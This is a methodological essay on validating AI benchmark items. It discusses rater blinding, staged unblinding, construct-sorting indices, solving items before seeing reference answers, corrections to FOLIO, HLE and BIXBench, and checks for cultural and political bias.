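Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, rechecked two datasets that test whether models can translate English into formal logic. For example, an item might ask for "All birds sing" as a formula meaning that, for anything, if it is a bird, then it sings. A PhD student and a research fellow, both with coursework in logic, checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. Each took half of the entries and then checked the other's half. They had no access to the outputs of the models that the team later evaluated.

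The two reviewers found wrong reference formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. The FOLIO figure counts a story of about six sentences as one entry, so a wrong formula for one sentence makes the whole entry wrong. The reviewers disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries, and settled these cases by discussion.

All three models did better on the corrected data. On FOLIO, Gemma 4 31B-it rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, Qwen3-30B-A3B from 47.5% to 58.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 48.4% to 61.5%. Withholding the models' outputs from the reviewers makes these gains more credible. If the reviewers had seen Gemma's formulas, a sceptic could say that they had changed the reference answers to match those formulas. The same objection could be raised against HLE-Verified, a rechecked edition of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, because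 its adjudicators saw model answers.

Some bias towards a tested model's reasoning could remain, although Brunello and colleagues say their precaution rules it out. A language model had supplied the English meanings of the symbols in the formulas, and the researchers then checked those meanings by hand. If that model interprets sentences as one of the tested models does, some of its tendencies could have entered the corrected data. The tested models also received the corrected symbols along with each sentence, so part of the gain may come from clearer instructions.

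### Staged unblinding in BusinessCaseBench

Sometimes the same people have to judge an item and then look at a model's answer to it. In staged unblinding, they receive the withheld information in steps and record a judgement before each step.

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* for BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions about business-school cases. Each question comes with a reference solution from the instructor's notes and a checklist of grading criteria that a language model wrote from that solution. Another model grades the answers. Three people who had experience grading business cases checked the questions and the grading in a web interface that controlled what they could see. The results below come from ten assignments that all three completed.

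| Step | What the annotator sees for the first time | What the annotator records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The case, question and reference solution | Whether the question and solution are usable | 100% yes for both |
| 2 | Nothing new | Their own checklist, with at least three criteria | 10.7 criteria on average |
| 3 | A model's answer | Which of their own criteria it meets | Correlation of 0.54 with the automated scores |
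| 4 | The automated checklist | Whether it is acceptable | 100% acceptable or mainly acceptable |
| 5 | The automated score and the reasoning for it | Whether it is acceptable | 96% acceptable or mainly acceptable |
| 6 | Both checklists side by side | Whether they match | 96% matched, or differed but were both valid |
| 7 | Both scores side by side | Which score they prefer | 74% preferred the automated score or saw no difference |

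Only the first step screens the item. An annotator who thinks the question is badly formed must say so before seeing whether a model could answer it, and the assignment can end there. The second step protects the grading criteria, because annotators who had already read a polished answer might write criteria that it happens to meet.

In the third step, the annotators' own scores came within ten percentage points of the automated ones only 40% of the time. Two steps later, after reading the automated scores and the reasoning, they accepted 96% of them. They may have been sensibly tolerant, since people who grade open-ended answers often differ, or they may have been anchored by the automated scores. If Patel and colleagues had asked only whether the automated scores looked acceptable, readers would have seen the high acceptance rate but not the earlier disagreement.

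The perfect result in the first step is weak evidence that the questions are good. Patel and colleagues had already filtered them automatically and inspected every one by hand, so few bad ones were left to find. Ten assignments would probably miss a fault that affects one question in twenty. No group saw everything at once, so the study also can't show how much the staging changed people's judgements.

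The method adapts easily to a short item like the one about Sam. The rater first sees the scene and the options without the reference answer. The rater chooses an option and notes any other that seems defensible. The form then shows the reference answer, and the rater scores the item on each criterion. Once the whole pool is locked, the developers may show the rater what models answered. If the rater then lowers a score from 4 to 2, the form keeps both scores and the reason for the change.

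### How results leak to raters

A rater can break the blinding in seconds by pasting an item into a chatbot, whether out of curiosity or to save time. The rater then knows how one model answered, and the chatbot's provider may have a copy of an unpublished test question. Raters who already use AI tools, as all the NICE raters did, are more tempted to do this. Developers should forbid it in the instructions, explain why, and ask at the end whether anyone did it anyway. Raters will answer more honestly if they get paid even when they admit it. Developers can then check whether the averages change without the affected ratings.

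Public leaderboards reveal less about single items but still create expectations. Raters who recheck a well-known benchmark may know that leading models score above 90% on it and assume that the remaining errors are caused by flaws in the benchmark. New benchmarks also have this problem if their writers borrowed material. Qi and colleagues identified 18 existing benchmarks that they could adapt, and a rater who works on AI might recognise an adapted task and remember that models do well on it.

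The writers may also have seen model failures while drafting. Some teams deliberately keep the items that models get wrong to make the test hard. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from pairs of research proposals, one describing a real experiment and the other containing an added flaw. They removed the pairs that a group of models had solved in both presentation orders, leaving 1,858 pairs. They point out that this filter selects for difficulty and does not test validity.

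A filter like this can raise the share of faulty items even if raters never see the models' results. For example, a pool of 1,000 items might include 50 with wrong reference answers. Models might get credit on 800 of the 950 sound items but only 10 of the faulty ones, because a good answer to a faulty item usually counts as wrong. If the developers delete every item the models got credit for, they keep 150 sound items and 40 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty items from 5% to 21%.

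Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in computing check a sample of the benchmark's items, and estimated that 86% of all its items are valid (95% confidence interval, 81% to 91%). The estimate doesn't show how many of the faulty items, about one in seven, are due to the filter. Developers who filter items by difficulty should have blinded raters screen the remaining items, and should report how many they started with.

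### What the blinding in NICE protects

Qi and colleagues write that their twelve raters were "blinded to subsequent model evaluation results". The word "subsequent" suggests that the raters couldn't know the results because the models hadn't been evaluated yet.

If so, no rater could have marked an item down because GPT-5.5 had failed it in the official test, and the developers didn't have to rely on anyone's discretion to prevent this. In BusinessCaseBench, by contrast, a model's answer already existed, so the blinding depended on the software hiding it and on people not looking for it elsewhere.

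Raters who finish before the models are tested can still try items on a chatbot or guess which ones models will fail. A rater who believes that models can't read body language might be more forgiving of a vague scene about gestures, because it seems to test something important. The statement also covers only the raters, so the two writers may have tested drafts on models, which could have shaped the pool before any rater saw it.

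Readers also can't confirm that the ratings came before the model runs without the dates of the last rating and the first run, counting informal trials. It would also help to state whether anyone changed an item after the official runs of 29 April 2026, because this kind of blinding ends once results exist.

### Errors that blinded raters share

Blinding removes the influence of model results and nothing else. Raters who all overlook the same fault will still approve the item.

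Human checkers can miss many errors, as they did in MALLS, a dataset of sentences and formulas generated by GPT-4. Its creators set aside 1,000 entries as a human-checked test set. Brunello and colleagues examined 100 of these, and 42 had wrong formulas. GPT-4's plausible formulas may have anchored the original checkers, or the checkers may have been in a hurry or not known enough logic. Hiding test results from them wouldn't have fixed any of these problems.

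In such cases a model's disagreement can be useful because the model doesn't share all of the raters' assumptions. Brunello and colleagues tested this by having models judge the reference formulas and having people review the suspicious ones first. With Gemma as the judge, reviewing 20% of the FOLIO entries brought the dataset to 90% accuracy. Reviewing the original entries in random order would have required checking 76% of them to reach the same accuracy.

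Those figures come from a simulation in which the human reviewer corrects every faulty entry perfectly. A real reviewer would see that the model had rejected a formula and might too readily accept any replacement it suggested. Here too, the reviewer should write their own formula before seeing the model's. For a new benchmark, they can lock the blinded ratings, then use the models' disagreements to decide which items to recheck.

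## Checking what an item measures and whether its wording and answer hold up

A high score for validity or clarity may only mean that the raters noticed nothing wrong with an item. Raters can test these qualities more directly with two tasks. They can check what an item measures by assigning it to one of several constructs without knowing which one the writer intended. They can check its wording and answer by solving it before they see the reference answer.

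### Rating relevance and sorting by construct

To rate relevance, raters read the definition of one construct and score how well the item represents it. The validity score in NICE is one such rating. Relevance ratings are quick to collect, but raters who know what the writer wanted to measure tend to look for a connection and find one. In *Scale Pretesting*, a review of ways to try out questionnaire items, Howard (2018) warns that relevance ratings may be poor at catching items that fit two constructs equally well. Such an item can still get a high score because it fits the one construct raters are asked about.

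In a sorting task, raters read the definitions of several similar constructs and put each item under the one it represents best. Howard includes an "any other construct" option for items that fit none of the definitions, so that raters don't have to choose the closest one.

Anderson and Gerbing (1991), in *Predicting the Performance of Measures in a Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, proposed two indices for the results:

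> Proportion of substantive agreement = raters who choose the intended construct ÷ all raters
>
> Substantive-validity coefficient = (raters who choose the intended construct − raters who choose the strongest rival) ÷ all raters

The proportion runs from 0 to 1 and the coefficient from −1 to 1. A negative coefficient means more raters chose a rival construct than the intended one.

The coefficient also reflects how the other votes are divided. Suppose 12 of 20 raters choose the intended construct, a proportion of 0.60. If the other eight all choose the same rival construct, the coefficient is (12 − 8) ÷ 20 = 0.20, and the writers know which construct raters confuse with the intended one. If the eight are split evenly among four rivals, the coefficient is (12 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.50, and the item is more likely to be vague than to measure another specific construct.

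Anderson and Gerbing tested the method on personality questionnaires with two groups of 20 people, and the groups gave similar results. The coefficient helped predict which items a factor analysis would keep. Factor analysis groups items by how similarly people answer them, and by one common rule it needs ten respondents per item, or 350 people for a 35-item questionnaire.

### An item that rates well and sorts badly

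To make the Sam item feel more like a real conversation, its writers might replace "How does Sam most likely feel?" with "What should Leo say next?" and offer replies such as "Do you want to talk about it?" and "Great, that's settled then." The item is still meant to measure the ability to infer a feeling that someone has not stated.

Twenty raters give the new version an average relevance of 4.4 out of 5, because choosing a good reply is hard without noticing that Sam is unhappy. Another twenty raters sort a set of items that includes both versions.

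| | "How does Sam most likely feel?" | "What should Leo say next?" |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring an unspoken feeling (intended) | 16 | 7 |
| Choosing a fitting reply | 2 | 11 |
| Finding information in a text | 1 | 1 |
| Any other construct | 1 | 1 |
| Proportion of substantive agreement | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Substantive-validity coefficient | 0.70 | −0.20 |

The rating and the sort are both right, because the new version is relevant to inferring feelings but has more to do with choosing replies. A model that fails it may have misread Sam, or it may have recognised his regret and picked a tactless reply, and the score can't show which. A high relevance rating, or a high I-CVI calculated from such ratings, would not reveal this problem.

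The writers can restore the old question or move the item to a different construct. They could also leave the item as it is if the benchmark reports only one overall score for social ability, since that score covers both skills. But NICE divides its items among 11 dimensions, including adaptive learning and observational imitation. A scene in which a newcomer copies a colleague's greeting could belong to either, and asking raters to sort such items would show whether they can tell the two dimensions apart.

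### What sorting adds in practice

Published questionnaires show how much relevance ratings can miss. In *Content Validation Guidelines*, Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues (2019) collected 112 new scales from four journals of management and applied psychology. They had 5,150 online workers either rate or sort the items, comparing each scale with two related constructs.

The average relevance rating was 87% of the maximum, with a standard deviation of 6 points, so almost every scale looked good. The substantive-validity coefficient averaged 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.29, and ranged from −0.52 to 0.95. Even allowing for the coefficient's wider possible range, its values were about twice as spread out as the relevance ratings. The lowest value came from a published scale whose items people mostly assigned to a different construct.

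Raters can also score every item against every construct, a method that Colquitt and colleagues take from Hinkin and Tracey. It suits items that may properly draw on two abilities, but it is tiring, and the summary index can mislead. Suppose raters give the "What should Leo say next?" version 4.4 for inferring feelings, the intended construct, 4.6 for choosing a reply and 1.6 for finding information. The index averages the intended construct's lead over each rival, here −0.2 and 2.8, and divides by the number of scale points minus one, which gives 1.3 ÷ 4, or about 0.33. Colquitt and colleagues would call that "strong" for a whole questionnaire scale, although raters scored one rival higher than the intended construct. Developers who use this method should therefore report the lead over each rival separately.

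The result of a sorting task depends on which rival constructs raters can choose. If the only alternative to inferring feelings is solving equations, every rater will sort the Sam item correctly and the developers will learn nothing. Colquitt and colleagues recommend rivals that are familiar, concern the same person or thing as the intended construct, and are neither its causes nor its effects. A rival also shouldn't contain the intended construct, as "emotional intelligence" would here. In Colquitt and colleagues' norms, a coefficient of 0.67 is only "moderate" when the rivals are weakly related to the intended construct, but "very strong" when they are closely related.

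Benchmark developers can use the indices but not these norms, because the norms come from laypeople sorting statements such as those in attitude surveys. Colquitt and colleagues suspect that tests with an answer key need expert raters. Howard says sorting tasks typically use 20 to 30 raters and cites work suggesting that five can be enough. But with five, one rater switching from the intended construct to the strongest rival lowers the coefficient by 0.4.

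Sorting also can't show how a model will solve an item, because raters judge what the item would require of a person. Lin gives the example of asking a model to describe how a highly conscientious person would organise their week. Lin argues that this item mainly measures whether the model follows instructions, though many people would sort it under conscientiousness. Adding "following instructions" to the list of constructs would at least prompt raters to consider that possibility.

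Lin also cites a test of whether models can track another person's false belief. GPT-4's accuracy on one version fell from 97.5% to 0% when researchers changed the scene to put an object on a box instead of in it. Raters would probably assign both versions to the same construct. To find shortcuts that models use to answer items, developers need to compare the models' answers to several versions of an item after the ratings are locked.

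Model scores alone are not a good substitute for sorting. Models that do well on one task may do well on another because both tasks measure the same ability, or only because large models do better than small ones on most tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the main "ability" extracted by standard factor analysis was apparently a stand-in for model size. Kearns's method accounts for size first, but needs results from many models, which a new benchmark doesn't have.

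### How well benchmarks define their constructs

Raters need definitions to sort items, and many benchmarks lack usable ones. The review by Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini picked out 522 that seemed to introduce a suitable benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then read these papers and kept 445.

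| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| The construct has several parts | 61.2% |
| The paper presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The paper compares results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| The paper compares models with people | 32.4% |
| The paper uses statistical tests or reports uncertainty when comparing results | 16.0% |

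Together, the first two rows imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. Raters can still use a contested definition to sort items, provided the developers write it down and the raters apply it as written. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part of a multi-part construct separately, which makes it more important that raters can tell the parts apart.

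The 53.4% figure is generous because an argument that the tasks resemble real work could count as evidence, so it doesn't mean that raters checked the items in half of the benchmarks. The figures are also approximate, since two experts who independently reviewed the same 46 papers had an average chance-corrected agreement of only 0.52.

Bean and colleagues also advise developers to separately test any skill that an item requires but isn't meant to measure. For instance, if an item demands a strict data format, developers can first ask the model to put a given word into that format.

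### Sorting again after a revision

Fixing a real fault in an item can make it drift from the construct it is meant to measure. Suppose several raters object that Sam might look away for many reasons, so the writer adds a line in which Sam says quietly, "I wish I'd gone." The average clarity score rises from 3.4 to 4.9, and "Regretful" is now the only option that fits.

But Sam now states his feeling, so the item mostly tests whether a model can find it in the text. Of 20 new raters, 5 sort the item under inferring an unspoken feeling and 14 under finding information. The coefficient falls from 0.70 for the original to −0.45. The relevance score may hardly change, since the item is still about how Sam feels.

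Several small, sensible edits can together change what an item measures, and raters who rescore the item can easily miss the change if they also scored the original. In NICE, the raters who had given an item a low score judged its new version. They are the right people to decide whether the revision fixes their complaint, but a rater who objected to an unclear gesture will focus on whether the gesture is now clear. These raters also remember the original and may read its purpose into the revision.

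Developers should have new raters re-sort an item after any change to its scene, question, options or scoring rule, though not after correcting a spelling mistake. These raters shouldn't have seen the earlier version, and they should receive revised and unrevised items mixed together so they don't know which have changed.

### Solving an item before seeing its answer

People who misread a sentence usually believe they have understood it, so they may rate it as perfectly clear. For example, ten raters might give the version of the Sam item with "Regretful", "Relieved" and "Angry" an average of 4.6 out of 5 for clarity. If six of them then choose "Regretful" and four choose "Relieved" when they solve it without the reference answer, they have interpreted the item differently despite finding it clear.

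A clear question can also have a wrong answer. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes three faulty items from existing benchmarks. One gives 15 as the number of NATO members, although the alliance now has 32. In another, the reference solution uses the wrong number of coins from the question. The third has three equally plausible options about Arab culture, but only one is marked correct. Raters could reasonably give the NATO question full marks for clarity, but anyone who answered it from current knowledge would find the error.

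The Jais team had three language models audit 15 benchmark sets and removed the 5.3% of items that all three flagged. Requiring all three to agree prevents one model's mistake from removing a sound item, but it also leaves in any faulty item that one model misses.

*From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) used human solvers to check commonsense questions written by language models, with 300 questions from each of 11 models. Each question had two options and counted as valid only if two people both chose the answer the model marked as correct. The share of valid questions ranged from 10% for the weakest model to about 46% for the best.

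Two solvers may be too few, because people sometimes guess. If both guess on a three-option item, they will both choose the reference answer one time in nine. Solvers can also reach the reference answer for the same bad reason as the writer. It helps to ask for a one-sentence explanation and a confidence rating with each answer.

Raters who solve the items should do the same task as the models. Qi and colleagues asked two internal raters to pick the best and worst response to each NICE scene, but a model has to rank all the responses. When a scene has three responses, the best and worst determine the whole ranking. When it has six, 24 rankings share the same best and worst, and a model gets no credit for any of the 23 that differ from the reference ranking. To test the reference rankings for six-response scenes, raters would have to rank every response.

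Solving takes longer than rating and requires people who can do the task. A team with a small budget can have every rater score clarity but only two or three solve each item, then add solvers wherever an answer differs from the reference. If some items still puzzle the team, it can use the cognitive interviews Howard describes, in which people think aloud as they answer. His examples include the statement "I am organized and a hard-working worker", which gives an organised but lazy person no good answer. He cautions that different interviewers can find very different faults, so interviews are better for explaining a problem than for counting how many items have one.

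### Telling an ambiguous item from a hard one

When solvers miss the reference answer, the developers need to know whether the item is hard or ambiguous. An item is hard if it has a defensible answer that many people fail to reach, and ambiguous if competent people can reach different answers without making a mistake. The developers can look first at the pattern of answers, but the solvers' reaction to the official explanation is better evidence.

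| Solvers' answers | Their reaction to the explanation | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered, with low confidence | They find their own mistake | The item is hard |
| Split between two options, with high confidence | They name an assumption that makes their answer right | The item is ambiguous |
| Mostly the same, but different from the reference answer | They find a mistake in the explanation | The reference answer is wrong |
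| Mostly guesses or blanks | They can't follow it | The solvers lack the expertise |

Solvers should write down their reasoning before they read the explanation. They can then check whether the explanation relies on anything beyond the item and the knowledge the item is meant to test. For example, if the explanation for "Regretful" mentions that Sam had wanted to live abroad for years, it relies on a fact the solvers weren't given.

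Another check is to add the missing detail and give the item to new solvers. Some people say there are three days between Monday and Friday, and others say four. If the question adds "not counting Monday or Friday", nearly everyone will say three, which shows that the original was ambiguous. More careful wording doesn't make a difficult multiplication easier. The added detail must settle only what the question means, because a hint about the method also makes a hard item easier.

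Comparing solvers with different levels of expertise can also help distinguish hard items from ambiguous ones. Experts should reach the reference answer to a hard item more often than beginners. On an ambiguous item, experts may disagree with each other as much as beginners do, or more, because they can think of more meanings. This check is less reliable for social questions, where solvers from different cultures may disagree for good reasons.

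### HLE-Verified

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Low scores on it are supposed to reflect difficulty, but faulty questions can also lower scores. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked how many of the questions were faulty, judging each item's problem, answer and rationale separately. The problem had to contain enough information for a definite solution. The answer had to be correct, including its units and format. The rationale, or worked solution, had to be sound and lead to that answer.

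In the first stage, outside experts judged each part of an item, and several language models attempted each problem, with eight tries allowed. Internal reviewers then saw both sets of results and accepted an item only if they had positive reasons to trust both its problem and its answer. They accepted 668 items without changes. A faulty rationale alone did not exclude an item, because HLE scores only the final answer, but it could reveal a hidden assumption that needed further review.

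The second stage covered items in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science that looked repairable. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and language models could suggest more. Internal experts chose or combined these proposals, making as few changes as possible and trying to preserve what the item tested. This produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 are in an "uncertain" set, each labeled with the reason for doubt and the expertise needed to settle it.

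Checking the problem statement, answer and rationale separately showed which parts of an item were faulty. Among the items that did not pass the first stage, most problem statements were valid, but only about half of the answers were, and more rationales were invalid than valid. Only 30.0% of these physics problems were judged valid, and most of the others were rated uncertain rather than definitely wrong. In mathematics, over 92% of the problem statements were valid, but 36.8% of the answers were wrong. A single "quality" score would not have shown whether an item had a vague problem that needed rewriting or a wrong answer that only needed replacing.

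Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions and report that accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points. The table shows five of these models. Its last two columns cover only items whose problem or answer was corrected.

| Model | HLE | HLE-Verified | Corrected items, before | Corrected items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
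| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The faulty items had looked like some of the hardest in the benchmark. GPT-5.2 got one in seven of them right before the corrections and more than half afterward. Scores on the whole benchmark rose less because most items kept the same problem and answer. The order of the models barely changed, so in this case the faults distorted how capable the models seemed more than how they ranked.

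Some of the gain may come from reference answers that moved towards what models tend to say, since the internal reviewers had seen the models' solutions and models had also proposed repairs. The checks were also uneven, because an item that several strong models failed could trigger another expert review, while a wrong reference answer that the models shared would not have triggered one.

The authors all work at Alibaba, some of them on the Qwen Team, which builds Qwen3-Max-Thinking. They therefore have an interest in the results, but there is no sign that the revisions favoured their model. It gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9.0 for the seven models with published figures. A stronger test would have outside experts solve a sample of the revised items without seeing any model's answer, then compare their answers with the new reference answers.

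One of the published corrections may also have changed what an item measures. It concerns speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts a draft if both models are the same. The original answer was "less than 1", because small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations can make the two outputs differ. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. The item now seems to reward knowledge of the algorithm rather than of real hardware. Adding "in theory" to the question would make it clear that the answer is 1, and sorting the item again would show whether it still belongs in the category its author chose.

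### Ambiguity in agent tasks

Agent tasks require a model to do a piece of work, such as analysing a dataset. They have more parts that can conflict, because a task may include data files, a reference program and a scoring script as well as the instruction. BIXBench has 205 such tasks in bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. Experts rechecked 50 of them and revised the question, the answer or both in 17.

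In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided these revisions into 24 issues that could each be fixed independently. They traced 21 to the instructions and three to the reference solutions. Many of the unclear instructions use ordinary words that seem precise until someone has to calculate with them.

| Wording | Possible meanings |
|---|---|
| "Average density" | The density over the whole genome, or the average of each chromosome's density |
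| "Sites" | Different places in the genome, or rows in the data |
| "Benign" variants | Only those labelled benign, or also those labelled likely benign |
| Coverage depth | The average over the whole genome, or only over the parts with data |

The choice can change the answer a lot. Suppose one chromosome is 10 units long and has 20 sites, and another is 90 units long and has 90. The density over both is 110 ÷ 100 = 1.1 sites per unit. The densities of the two chromosomes are 2 and 1, so their average is 1.5. An agent could therefore report 1.1 when the reference answer is 1.5 without making a mistake in biology or arithmetic.

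Other instructions left out a decision the author had made in the reference program. One task asked for a comparison of gene activity in disease and control samples, and the program adjusted for sex although the instruction didn't mention it. Tu and colleagues distinguish such choices from details an agent can discover for itself, such as file and column names. A task is ambiguous if the agent has to guess the author's statistical method, whereas having to look for a column only makes it harder.

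The difference is less clear when experts would all make the same choice. If any competent analyst would adjust for sex with these data, a task that leaves out the instruction to do so tests expertise. Adding the instruction makes the task easier and mainly tests whether the model follows directions. Developers could have a few experts analyse the data without seeing the reference program. If all of them adjust for sex, the short instruction can stay. If they differ, the instruction needs the extra detail, and raters should sort the revised task again.

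The figure of 21 out of 24 partly depends on how Tu and colleagues classify faults. They prompt their auditing tool, BenchGuard, to lean towards attributing a fault to the instruction when it could lie in either the instruction or the reference solution. If they classified the experts' revisions the same way, some of the 21 could equally count as faults in the solution. Some of the authors work at Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks.

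The experts' revisions were not a perfect standard either. In one task, the reference program dropped two samples that the instruction did not mention. All five language models that Tu and colleagues used as auditors flagged this, but the experts did not. In another, the experts told agents to report a decimal instead of a percentage, although the scoring method already accepted both. The best single model exactly identified 13 of the experts' 24 issues, and the five together identified 20. The five produced 383 findings in total, including duplicates, for people to sort through.

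A reviewer who only read the instruction would miss some of these faults. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, had been through several rounds of human review, including review by nine subject experts, before Tu and colleagues found 12 defects that its authors later confirmed. One instruction named a different data file from the one in the reference program. Another asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a code that describes a molecule's structure, but the scoring script searched the list for the drugs' ordinary names. Both instructions look clear, but a reviewer who had done the second task as instructed and run the scoring script would have seen a correct answer fail.

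## Checking items for bias and hidden value assumptions

Raters won't discover a value assumption by solving an item if they share that value with its writers. Ten raters who agree that "a son's place is near his mother" will all choose the reference answer for Leo's reply that reflects this belief, and they will find the item clear and correct. They will probably notice the assumption only if the form includes a question about it or someone on the panel disagrees with it.

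### Four checks instead of one score

Qi and colleagues' neutrality score, like their reliability score, combines several possible faults. Four narrower questions, shown here with invented items, make it easier to tell which fault an item has.

| Check | Faulty item | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Does the wording stereotype a group or use loaded terms? | "Like most old people, Ana's neighbour is hopeless with phones. What should Ana offer to do?" | "Ana's neighbour can't get her new phone to connect. What should Ana offer to do?" |
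| Does the answer need knowledge from one culture that the item isn't meant to test? | "Tom gives his host chrysanthemums, and her smile fades. Why?" | Add: "Where she grew up, people take these flowers to funerals." |
| Does the reference answer assume a contested value? | "Mei wants to study music, but her parents want her to study medicine. What should she do?" Reference answer: follow her parents' wishes. | "Which reply shows that Mei understands what worries her parents?" |
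| Does the item favour a political side? | "List three harms of a higher minimum wage." | Add a matching item that asks for three benefits. |

A rater who answers "yes" should quote the words at fault and say who would lose a point or take offence because of them. A writer can do little with "This is biased", but can see from "In my country chrysanthemums are an ordinary gift" what knowledge the item takes for granted.

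Political slant may be visible only in the whole pool. An item that asks for three harms of a policy is reasonable on its own, so raters could approve thirty such items one by one without noticing that only two others ask for benefits. Someone needs to read all the political items together.

Repairing an item can also reveal too much of its answer. The added line about funerals supplies most of the answer, so new raters should sort the item again. Translation can have the same effect. *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews* (Gierl, Rogers and Klinger, 1999) cites an example from earlier work, in which an English question asked where a bird with webbed feet was most likely to live. The Swedish version translated "webbed feet" as "swimming feet", which made it obvious that the answer was the sea.

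Even a faithful translation keeps the original's cultural content. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured this content in MMLU, the knowledge test of which MMLU-Pro is a harder version. Annotators labelled 2,850 questions and found that 28% required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Model rankings changed when the researchers scored only the culturally sensitive questions.

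Questions in this 28% can still be valid in the right test. A question about American law belongs in a test of American law, but a model's failure on it is weak evidence that its Swahili is poor. Singh and colleagues therefore released the culturally sensitive and culturally neutral questions as separate subsets, so that developers can report both scores.

Writing a test for one culture doesn't remove the problem either. The item with three plausible options that *Jais 3* reported in 2026 came from ArabCulture, a benchmark made for Arab culture. Customs differ among Arab countries and families, so an answer key that allows only one option can present one family's custom as common to all of them.

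### When a value assumption belongs in the item

The answer about a son's place would be acceptable if the question asked what Leo's older relatives, in a named town, would expect him to say. Raters can test an item by asking whether someone who has the intended ability but rejects the value could still answer correctly. A person who thinks sons owe their mothers nothing special can still know what the relatives expect. But if the question is "What should Leo say?", that person has to give an answer they disagree with or lose the point.

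Items on local norms should therefore name the place and ask what people there expect. Raters can then check a factual question, whether people there hold the norm, though the answer may vary with age, region or class. Some NICE items properly assume a Chinese norm. When 14 Chinese adults took the NICE test, they matched the experts' rankings 70.4% of the time on average. They may have made mistakes on the rest, or the experts' view of appropriate behaviour may be less widely shared than the answer key implies.

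The definition of a subject can also contain cultural assumptions. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, ask whether such a definition prevents some people from showing what they know. Their example is wild rice cultivation, a centuries-old tradition in American Indian communities in Minnesota that draws on science, mathematics, history and agriculture. A student could learn a lot of science through that work and find none of it on a test built around a different way of life.

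Benchmarks of social skill are open to the same criticism. If the developers define good communication as saying directly what you want, the items will penalise polite hints. Raters who only compare the items with that definition will miss the bias, because the items fit it. The rating form should therefore let raters object to the definition itself, and raters should see the definition before the writers have produced many items from it.

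### A lone objection in a panel of ten

If nine raters give an item 5 for neutrality and one gives it 1, the average is 4.6, well above the NICE threshold of 3.5. With seven scores of 5 and three of 1, the average is still 3.8, so an item can pass even if three in ten raters object as strongly as the scale allows.

Averaging scores makes sense when raters have much the same information and differ through small errors of judgement. When raters check for bias, they often have different information. For example, only one rater on a panel of ten might have grown up where chrysanthemums belong on graves, and the other nine would score the item without knowing this.

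| Method | What happens to nine scores of 5 and one of 1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.6, so the item passes | Raters who don't see a problem outvote the one who does |
| Averages by group, for groups of eight and two | 5.0 and 3.0 | One person can swing a small group's average |
| Veto that triggers review | The item goes to review | Many sound items go to review too |
| Mirrored items | New raters judge versions with the groups swapped | Some items have no natural counterpart |

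Separate averages for each group of raters are especially useful when opposing groups agree. Harrison (2025), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how language models discuss contentious topics. A single overall average could have shown a slant even if only Republicans had perceived one. The participants judged models' answers, but developers can report ratings of political test items in the same way. They should choose the groups before collecting the ratings, because if they divide a panel in enough ways, some division will show a gap between groups by chance.

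A veto is the only one of these methods that guarantees that a lone objection is considered, but it can create a lot of work. If each of 12 raters independently and wrongly objects to 3% of sound items, about 31% of sound items will receive at least one objection. An objection should therefore start a review rather than delete the item. The objector explains the problem, and someone other than the item's writer looks for evidence, such as whether others from the same background read the item the same way. The developers then record the objection and the decision, even if they keep the item unchanged.

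### Swapping the group or the side

Raters may not know that a stereotype has influenced them. Mirrored items can reveal this. The writers make two versions of an item that differ only in the group or political side mentioned, and compare the responses.

For the scene about Sam, the second version could be about his sister Sara. Twenty raters see one version and twenty see the other, because a rater who saw both would probably try to be consistent. If 16 choose "Regretful" for Sam but only 9 choose it for Sara, the reference answer seems to depend partly on what people expect of sons and daughters. A difference of two or three raters would mean little in groups this small. If the item is meant to test what a particular community expects of sons and daughters, a difference may be the correct result.

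The swap must leave everything else in the item unchanged, which is difficult. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks that used paired sentences to test language systems for stereotyping. It found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear account of what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions about stereotypes. For example, if one sentence calls a group poor and its partner calls another group rude, the pair changes both the group and the insult, so a model's preference for one sentence could come from either change.

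### How OpenAI and Anthropic built their political tests

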